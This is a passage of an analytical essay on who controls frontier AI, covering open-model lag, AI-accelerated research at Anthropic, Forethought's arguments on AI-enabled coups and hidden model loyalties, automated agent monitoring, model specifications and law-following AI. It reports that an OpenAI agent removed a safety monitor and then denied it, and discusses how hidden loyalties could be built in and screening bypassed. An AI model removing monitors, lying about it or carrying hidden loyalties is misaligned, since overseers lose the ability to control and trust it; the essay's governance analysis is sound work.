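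Developers share control of computing power more than anything else on the list, because many of them rent it. A cloud company can cut a developer off, but it can't easily change how a model behaves or what the developer uses the computing power for. Anthropic, for instance, decides how much of its computing power goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). This figure is conservative because Anthropic classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

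A *model specification* is a developer's written account of how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow. Developers train models to follow it, with imperfect results, so the few people who write it influence a huge number of conversations that nobody reviews. Updates extend this influence, because a customer who has carefully tested one version knows much less about the next.

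Governments hold almost none of these levers for closed models. The US government took Fable 5 off the market in June by sending a letter, and Anthropic's staff switched the model off. Open weights spread control much more widely, but then nobody can recall a dangerous model.

### How long a lead lasts

A capability jump gives the developer something that rivals, customers and governments do not yet have. The value of that lead depends on how long it lasts, and open-weight models offer a rough public measure of its length.

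*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a closed model first matched it on a common index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open model on December 3, when its lag had reached 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, toward questions they have seen. Interconnects, a newsletter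 about AI models, warns that averages can hide a very large gap on a single test. That gap may matter most for governance, since the US government's framework covers only hacking.

The same lag in months can also mean a bigger lead in ability when progress speeds up. Suppose the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every *D* months, and open models trail by *L* months. Closed models can then handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which makes the ratio 1.74. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3.

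The gap appears to be closing in Mozilla's data, where the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If current rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, because they have come close before and then fallen back. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

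All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a public lag of three months is really a lag of five months. Those two months can be valuable. The December findings about cryptography, for example, came from unreleased models, so for a time only the companies and the officials they told knew which protections were weak.

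### AI that helps build its successor

A developer can also use an unreleased model to make the next one, which may extend a short lead. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, at least collaborated with people on more than 90%, and was fully autonomous in none of the work measured.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages from July and grouped them into categories, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how people and AI divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0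 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises.

The obvious weakness of these figures is that Claude is grading work done by Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures, which should help. The share of work Claude does is also a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

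METR's autumn assessment measured speed more directly. After 11 weeks of access to internal data, the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If that estimate is right, AI alone made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast.

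Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the estimate, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. "Well-specified" tasks are those a computer can grade, and AI may help much less with vaguer ones. There is also some evidence on research judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% by April 2026.

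AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, but not yet enough to leave competitors behind. Governments should perhaps worry more about another of METR's findings, that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An official who relied on that report would have underestimated the company's progress, and only people with inside access could have corrected the mistake.

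### Seizing power without human cooperation

Developers' power has so far been limited from inside their companies as well as from outside. Training a frontier model takes many people, any of whom can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this kind of limit on companies, governments and armies.

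A coup is an illegal seizure of state power. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, an elected leader dismantles the courts, legislature and other checks until none can resist. Both need soldiers to follow orders or at least stand aside, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society no longer cooperated. A ruler who could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI would not face the same pressure.

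The report identifies three risk factors.

Military and government AI could be built to be loyal to one leader, even though there would be strong pressure to make it obey the law. Leaders have legitimate authority, so a demand that systems follow their orders can sound reasonable. It is also hard to specify in advance what a system should do when officials disagree about what the law requires. In a crisis, a head of state may use emergency powers to introduce loyal systems while scrutiny is weaker.

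An AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while favoring one person's interests. This would be very hard to arrange in a prominent model today, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI did that work, fewer people would see it. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to the models it helped to build, including ones that a government later bought.

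A few people might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts in strategy, hacking or weapons research. Rising training costs could reduce the number of frontier developers. Developers might also cut off staff access to dangerous abilities for good security reasons, while executives keep theirs. Someone with exclusive access could also use it to create the other two problems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that all three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. History offers limited guidance. Elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Davidson considers these democracies robust against military coups but less so against gradual ones, in which an elected leader could benefit from AI well before it had replaced any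 army's soldiers.

Anthropic's figures give some indication of how soon human witnesses might disappear inside a developer. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated system screened each action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. IT之家 reports that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sent only the 50 or so most urgent to a person. Automated screening is probably the only practical way to watch so many agents. But it makes the people who configure it very important, and an executive who could quietly change it would escape most of the remaining human scrutiny.

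### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Forethought proposes rules, technical enforcement, and a wider distribution of power. The rules would be part of laws, government contracts and model specifications, and would require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or build a secret loyalty into a model. Under the proposal, no single person could command enough military AI to take over a country, and armies would buy from several independent suppliers.

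To enforce these rules, outside auditors would examine training data and code as well as the finished model. Developers would split the work of building a model among separate teams and design their security to hold even against their own senior executives. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training, so that anyone with a copy of the fingerprint could detect later tampering. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

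A leader who wanted power could try to remove all these measures. The three researchers reply that the leader would need another party's consent to remove some of them, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The second point is persuasive, but the first looks weaker than it did in 2025. One of their examples is that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon did not have to rewrite Anthropic's terms, since it could exclude the company and look for a more compliant one.

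Using several suppliers also gives less protection than it seems to. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a disloyal 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Military AI that stops when the law is unclear would therefore be a poor safeguard, although it sounds cautious.

Security also conflicts with power-sharing. Each additional person with access to a dangerous ability might leak or misuse it, while restricting access to one office creates the danger the report describes. As a compromise, the report proposes sharing sensitive abilities with a limited group that includes auditors, public safety institutes and legislators from every major party, and giving hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems. The staged American releases of June 2026 resembled this early access for defenders, but the executive branch helped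 choose the recipients, and nothing guaranteed access for the legislature or the opposition.

### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes the concern about concentration much further. It is a short note, and Forethought calls it closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The note considers what happens after somebody builds *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. The argument runs as follows:

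1. The project that builds AGI can make it behave as intended.
2. Somebody must decide whose wishes and which rules the AGI follows. By default this is the project's governing board, which also settles unclear cases and can change the rules. The board therefore controls the AGI and the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
3. The AGI improves AI fast enough to produce *superintelligence*, which far exceeds human ability, within a short time.
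4. Superintelligence gives the project a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world, unless others check it quickly.
5. The project then determines what happens next. It may give power back, for example by publishing the weights, but only if it chooses to.

The conclusion needs every step, so it is less likely than any one of them. If, for illustration, each of the first four steps had a 70% chance given those before it, the conclusion would have a 24% chance. The note claims less than its title might suggest. It calls a rapid acceleration of AI progress "fairly likely", but says only that nobody can rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated in a single project.

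Steps 1 and 2 are much easier to accept than steps 3 and 4, and they matter even if the later steps are wrong. A board that controls how a widely used AI system behaves already has a good deal of power, though far less than a world government would have.

According to the note, a project run by a private company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because the company's own state can stop it. A state-run project has only foreign rivals to restrain it, and a coalition of states would have fewer rivals. Even so, Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary agreement, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. Its proposals are mainly meant to make a de facto world government less dangerous if one arises, and may do little to make one less likely.

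### Replies to both arguments

Unlike companies, states have armies, courts and police. For now, this is a very strong reply to concerns about developers' power, as Anthropic's compliance within hours showed in June. But the state's advantage depends on officials noticing a company's dangerous lead in time and on the state's forces not relying on that company's systems. Companies hold much of the evidence officials would need. And when the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it allowed 180 days, which would be a long time in an emergency.

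Rivals also catch up, within three months by Raschka's measure. The gap between two closed developers may be even smaller, as the separate cryptographic findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Competitors would speed up too, so the outcome depends on whether they can automate their research at nearly the same time. An equally good model is also not enough if a rival has far fewer chips to run it on.

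The evidence is mixed on whether bottlenecks might prevent such an acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, reports that in November none of six leading models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its office.

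Bottlenecks seem to be a stronger objection to the argument about world government than to the one about coups. A project that wanted to dominate the world would need factories, machines and energy on an enormous scale, and even a superintelligent designer would have to wait for people or robots to build them. An elected leader who wanted to weaken a court would need much less. Exclusive access to excellent legal and political advice might be enough to tip a close struggle.

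The remaining option is for a government to take control of frontier development. This could reduce racing between companies, pay for more safety work and better protect model weights from foreign spies. But Forethought's coup report warns that a single national project would increase all the dangers it describes. No other developer would have models good enough to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect both.

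The government's greater force is the best protection against a company that grows too powerful, but it becomes part of the problem once the officials who control that force also run the AI. The coup report therefore advises governments to centralize only if other risks require it, and even then to leave as much as possible in separate hands, overseen by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries. The January note predicts that if a private company gets to AGI first, the government will step in anyway and hastily set up its own project.

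## When legal authority and technical control diverge

A government that hastily took over an AI project would immediately have the legal right to run it, but would need much longer to learn where all the copies of the weights are, how to restart a failed training run and which alarms matter. Until then, it would depend on the people who ran the project before.

A *constitutional settlement*, which can be a national constitution, a statute, a treaty or a company charter, establishes who may make a decision. What happens after that depends on who has technical control. Usually the people with technical control do what those with legal authority decide, as in June, when Anthropic's staff carried out an order from the Commerce Department. Only a dispute shows whether legal authority or technical control is stronger, and this varies a lot from case to case.

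### Why a reform can change so little

The end of colonial rule in Latin America and of slavery in the American South had smaller economic effects than might be expected from such large political changes. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) offers a mathematical model of why. It distinguishes *de jure* power, which political institutions allocate, from *de facto* power, which a group gets from wealth, weapons or the ability to organize. Technical control is a kind of de facto power.

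The model has a small elite and a large number of citizens. The elite wants economic rules that hold wages down, and the citizens want competitive wages. Each period then runs as follows:

1. Society starts the period as either a democracy or a nondemocracy.
2. Members of both groups choose how much to spend on de facto power, for example on lobbying, bribery or armed force.
3. The elite's power equals its total spending multiplied by φ, a measure of how effective the spending is. The citizens' power equals the effect of their own spending, plus a random amount for how well they happen to organize, plus a fixed bonus η if the country is a democracy.
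4. The stronger group chooses the current economic rules and the political regime for the next period.

Citizens spend nothing because each would gain too little from winning to justify any contribution. Each member of the elite has much more at stake and keeps spending until another dollar would raise their expected gain by only a dollar.

Now suppose a reform brings democracy and gives the citizens their bonus. Winning is worth as much to the elite as before, and a dollar still costs a dollar, so its members spend more until their chance of winning is back where it was. If the elite has *M* members, each spends this much more than under nondemocracy:

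extra spending per member = η / (φ*M*)

With 20 elite members, φ = 1 and a bonus of 100, each member spends 5 more, which adds up to 100 and cancels the bonus. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*. Elections are real and power changes hands, but low-wage rules are as likely as before the reform. Citizens still gain something, because in a democracy they choose which public services the state provides. The elite is worse off, since it spends more for the same influence.

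Full cancellation depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | If it does not hold |
|---|---|
| Citizens greatly outnumber the elite | Citizens may invest in de facto power too, which changes the results considerably |
| The elite's spending works equally well in a democracy | If it works less well, the elite offsets only part of the reform |
| Each extra unit of de facto power costs the same | If the cost rises, the elite again offsets only part |
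| Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power | The offset need not be complete |
| Winning is valuable enough for the elite to keep spending | Democracy can become permanent |

Partial cancellation is therefore the more general prediction. The last assumption matters most to reformers. If the bonus is so large that citizens would outweigh an idle elite even in the citizens' worst year, a small investment gives the elite no chance of prevailing, and it may give up. Below that level, under the assumptions that produce full cancellation, a larger bonus makes elite rule more likely, so a fairly strong reform can do worse than a weak one. This happens because a larger bonus makes democracy worse for the elite, which gives it more reason to prevent democracy.

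Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a version of their model in which overthrowing a democracy takes more power than influencing its economic policy. The result can be what they call *captured democracy*, which survives for a long time while the elite gets its preferred rules even more often than under nondemocracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the American South after 1865 with England after 1688. Southern landowners lost the legal right to own people but kept their land, and used intimidation, disenfranchisement and limits on workers' movement to keep wages low for most of another century. England's Glorious Revolution strengthened Parliament and abolished trading monopolies and other privileges at about the same time, so there was less to gain through informal influence. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it. Acemoglu and Robinson say other mechanisms explain some countries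 better, such as those where a new elite copied the old one's worst practices.

Like the model's elite, AI developers are few and have a lot at stake, but they compete with one another, while members of the elite all want the same thing. The elite must also invest in its informal power again every period, whereas a developer gets technical control by building the system. That control can therefore survive a new statute even if nobody spends anything to resist the law.

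### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a company controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors answered to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as board chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but its executives learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

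OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Over the weekend they negotiated with him about a return, then appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Loyalty to Altman was probably not the only motive, because employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

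The employees had leverage because nobody else could run or improve the models. Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud and had not yet received much of the promised investment. Microsoft also had a license to use OpenAI's technology, and it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them.

Microsoft and OpenAI's employees would each have had much less leverage alone. The employees would have struggled to find enough chips to continue their work, and Microsoft would have had the existing models but few people who could build the next ones. Together, they could have rebuilt most of OpenAI outside the board's control.

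Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft soon received a nonvoting observer seat, which it later gave up.

The board's decision to remove Altman lasted less than five days, but its authority still gave it some leverage in the negotiations. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

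According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. They may well have had the power to destroy it, but doing so would mainly have moved the staff to Microsoft. They needed the power to keep the company running under somebody else, which they did not have.

The directors also gave employees little explanation for the dismissal and had no permanent successor ready, so a better-prepared board might have won. The employees' ability to refuse can also be a useful safeguard, since it would restrain an executive who wanted to misuse the company's models. Altman needed several hundred people to side with him. Forethought suggests that after AGI a chief executive might start ignoring the board. That would be easier if AI could by then replace those people.

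### Jon Postel and the root of the internet

The internet's naming system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A small file at the top of this system, the *root zone*, lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .de and so on) and the servers responsible for each. In January 1998, thirteen root servers gave out copies of this file. Network Solutions, a company working under an agreement with the US government, kept the master copy on one of them, and the other twelve copied it. Anyone who could edit the master copy could add or delete a top-level domain for nearly everybody online.

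Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had looked after the internet's names and numbers since its early days, with funding from government research contracts. His legal authority was unclear, but the people who ran the servers trusted him.

On January 28, Postel emailed the operators of the eight root servers that neither the government nor Network Solutions ran and asked them to copy the file from his machine instead, which they did. The servers at NASA, the US military and Network Solutions kept using the old source. Postel did not change the contents of the file, so ordinary users noticed nothing. But he could now have created new domains on most of the root servers, and the government was then preparing to decide who should have that power.

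Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, demanded that Postel reverse the change. Postel described it as a test and undid it within about a week.

Formal authority won here partly because Postel's control relied entirely on voluntary cooperation, and his employer depended on federal contracts. He also had little to gain from a fight. If the two groups of servers had started giving different answers, the same name could have led to different places, which would have damaged the system he had spent his career building. Unlike OpenAI's employees, who had somewhere else to go, the root server operators did not want to leave the common internet.

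The government then turned its vague claim into a procedure. On January 30 the Commerce Department published a proposal for managing the naming system. By the end of the year a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), had taken over coordination. Network Solutions had also agreed not to change the root zone without the government's written approval. From then on ICANN processed change requests, Commerce approved them, and Network Solutions, later part of Verisign, edited the root zone file.

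Commerce had described this as a transition that would end by September 30, 2000, but it kept the approval role for another 16 years. Officials mostly used the role to check that ICANN had followed its procedures. Other governments still disliked one country having a veto over a global system, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. In March 2014 Commerce announced that it would give up the role, provided no government or intergovernmental body replaced it.

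ICANN's participants took two years to agree on new checks on the organization. Under the resulting bylaws, a body representing internet businesses, users, governments and technical groups can remove ICANN's directors and reject its budgets. Four American states sued at the last moment to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on October 1, 2016.

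The servers worked that day as they had the day before. Verisign still edited the file, now under a contract with ICANN. The root server operators were still independent organizations, bound more by custom than by contract, and could in principle have switched to a different source, as eight of them did in 1998. The arrangement holds because a root server is useful only if it gives the same answers as the others. AI models lack this constraint, since a copy of a model works on its own.

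### Model specifications as private constitutions

AI companies also write documents that resemble constitutions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's model specification to a written constitution and the case law around it. General principles cannot cover every case, so the Model Spec includes examples and rules for resolving conflicts. Because the text is public, OpenAI has to make any change to it explicit.

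The core of the document is a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Some rules are fixed, such as the one against helping users make a bomb. Most are defaults that people can change. For instance, a user who wants to be insulted can override the default against abuse.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care over the work and those it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This makes training more important,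 because that is how developers shape a model's judgment.

The Model Spec's ranking of instructions barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new and old versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest, or "root", level. The "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights, already in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also stayed the same. Under a new section, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report evidence that somebody has compromised that oversight. Models should also not evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden task.

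But OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this. Whatever the practical effect, OpenAI needed no outside agreement to change who may waive a safety rule.

Any OpenAI employee can propose an amendment to the Model Spec, and dozens have contributed text. A group that includes research, product, safety, policy and legal staff approves the final version, and no one outside the company has a vote. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, while developers and users make choices within them.

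OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on the company's consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts, but did not comment on OpenAI's Model Spec itself. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

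Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The exercise was useful market research on the defaults, but OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot change. OpenAI lists as a limitation that nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

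A constitution also has to be enforced, and here that happens mainly through training. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for the older GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

These results predate both the October revision and the GPT-6 models. They cover simple, everyday text conversations, not attempts to trick the model or long tasks in which it acts as an agent, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring guides against human judgments, which helps, but a model may still overlook the same problems when grading as it does when answering.

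OpenAI gives four reasons why its models' behavior differs from the text of the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that only a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

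Comparing the document to a constitution accurately conveys its importance but is misleading about the checks on OpenAI. OpenAI writes the rules, interprets them, trains models on them and runs the main tests of compliance. In a constitutional democracy, different institutions would do most of those jobs. Publishing the rules is still valuable because outsiders can cite a specific rule and show that a model broke it.

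*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) would apply constitutional checks more widely. It argues that some AI systems have become centers of power, and that governance should treat them as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises. The paper is right that older legal categories fit AI poorly. But a system that follows a company's chain of command is not independent of the company, and listing the two separately could hide whose power the system exercises.

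### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another way to limit a developer's or operator's control is to make AI systems obey the law even when ordered to break it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, and it treats agents working for governments as especially important. It warns against the "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that helps.

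Today, an official who orders a crime usually needs subordinates to carry it out, and they may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment does not deter it. Courts could still punish the person who gave the order, but perhaps too late, and a head of government may control the prosecutors or be able to pardon accomplices. Building AI agents to refuse criminal orders would restore part of the old restraint before the harm occurs.

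OpenAI's October revision moves slightly in this direction. Mowshowitz reports that its explanation of what root-level rules are for puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command. Mowshowitz considers the reduced emphasis on those two a mistake.

One objection to requiring AI agents to obey the law is that laws can be unjust. People broke American law to hide escaped slaves, and a perfectly obedient machine would have turned the slaves in. A narrower rule, under which an agent refuses to commit crimes for its operator but doesn't volunteer to report other people's, avoids much of this problem. But it offers little protection against a ruler who already controls the legislature, because such a ruler can legalize an abuse before ordering it.

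The law is also often unclear, and someone has to decide how an agent should interpret it. If the developer decides through training, a private company becomes something like a court whose rulings take effect instantly everywhere. If the agent accepts whatever the government's lawyers say, it offers little protection from the government. The most workable approach is probably for agents to refuse only clear violations, follow court rulings once they exist, and send doubtful cases to a legally accountable human. But many constitutional crises consist mostly of doubtful cases, and systems that don't intervene while lawyers argue let a disloyal minority act unopposed, as Davidson warned.

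Agents also act on what people tell them, so an operator can deceive them by describing an illegal search as a training exercise or forging a warrant. The operator may also be able to split a crime into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different agent. Human subordinates can be deceived in the same ways, but they talk to one another afterwards and may discover what happened.

Governments would probably resist, too. The Pentagon has already excluded Claude over its built-in restrictions, and a ban on illegal acts is the same kind of restriction, although officials would find it harder to object to in public. The deeper, technical limitation is that whoever can retrain an agent can remove the ban, so the proposal protects people only while someone other than the would-be lawbreaker controls the weights or can inspect them.

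### Weights that nobody can recall

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone who downloads them do that kind of retraining. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta still owned the model, and its license forbade commercial use. Its lawyers could get particular copies taken down, but they had no list of who held the others.

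A recall of an AI model has to reach every copy, because any remaining copy can be duplicated. Suppose 1,000 people hold a model and each has an independent 99% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real holders would be less cooperative, and the ones officials worry about most would be the least likely to comply.

Safeguards inside the model do not solve this. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. That model is now old and was small even then, but anyone with a model's weights can still continue its training in any direction. The developer also cannot make anyone install a safer update.

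Governments keep some influence after an open model is released. The largest open models need many expensive chips, so most people use them through cloud companies, which officials can order to stop offering them. Such an order would cut off ordinary customers but not a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware. The danger from a released model can also shrink as defenders fix the weaknesses it can find.

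The permanence of an open release also has benefits. Companies that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight in June, which could not have happened to a company running its own copy of an open model. Because nobody can recall those copies, open weights protect users from sudden decisions by a developer or government, but they also make a dangerous release impossible to undo. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, which is a good reason to wait when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

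### Questions that reveal who holds control

A reader can work out who would prevail in a dispute under any statute, treaty or charter by asking a few questions and answering them with the names of particular people or organizations. If the same name keeps coming up, that party holds most of the control, whatever the document says.

1. Who can stop the system tonight, and whose help would they need? Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt, but the developer's staff or a cloud company would have to carry it out.
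2. If the people who run the system resigned together, who could keep it running safely?
3. Who can change how the system behaves, and who outside that group would find out?
4. Who has a complete working copy, or could get one without permission?
5. What does the operator need from others, such as chips, money or contracts, and how quickly could they withdraw it?
6. How would the person with the right to decide know that the operators had obeyed? If the only evidence is the operators' own report, the right to decide depends on their honesty.

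## Who drafts the new rules and why bargains fail

A government can accept having to trust a developer's reports while it can still easily shut the developer down. It has more to worry about if it expects the developer to be much stronger in three years, because the developer might then break the promises it makes today. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would prefer a certain deal to a fight, but one side would later have a reason to break it, and nobody could make that side comply.

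### Why a declining side may act first

The idea comes from research on war. Because war destroys lives and resources, both sides would do better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two convincing reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. Either they know things about their own strength that their rivals don't and can gain by misrepresenting that strength, or they face a commitment problem.

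Fearon uses the second reason to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. The rising state's growth would not be enough to cause war if that state could bind itself to making concessions later as well as now. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that the rising state's guarantee would be worthless once it was dominant.

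Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1 today and 9 later. If they fight now, the fight destroys a fifth of the total value and the winner takes the rest. The declining side has a 0.6 chance of winning today but only a 0.2 chance later.

acting now = 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 + 9) = 4.8

waiting, at most = 1 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 9) = 2.44

The 1 in the second line is what the declining side gets if the rising side gives up everything available today. Later, the rising side needs to offer only what the declining side could expect from a fight, which is 1.44, so the declining side acts now.

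Fighting is wasteful because it destroys 2 of the 10 units. The rising side can expect only 3.2 units from a fight and the other side 4.8, so both would prefer an equal split of 5 each. But only 1 unit is available today. Even if the other side took all of it, the rising side would have to promise it another 4 later, and would then have no reason to hand over more than 1.44.

The declining side does better by waiting only if its later chance of winning stays above about 0.53 (3.8 ÷ 7.2). A drop from 0.6 to 0.55 would therefore not start a fight, but a drop to 0.5 would. The losses from fighting deter surprisingly little, since with the other numbers unchanged, a fight would have to destroy about 76% of the value before waiting was better. The timing of the stakes matters more. If they were 5 today and 5 later, waiting could yield up to 5.8, and the declining side would have no reason to attack.

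In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power drive several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. These include preventive wars, preemptive attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory. Powell had earlier found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and domestic policy, so it is reasonable to try applying it to a government and a company.

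One weakness of the example is that it treats a fight as final. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If the loser survives and keeps growing, the winner soon faces the same problem.

### Rival states

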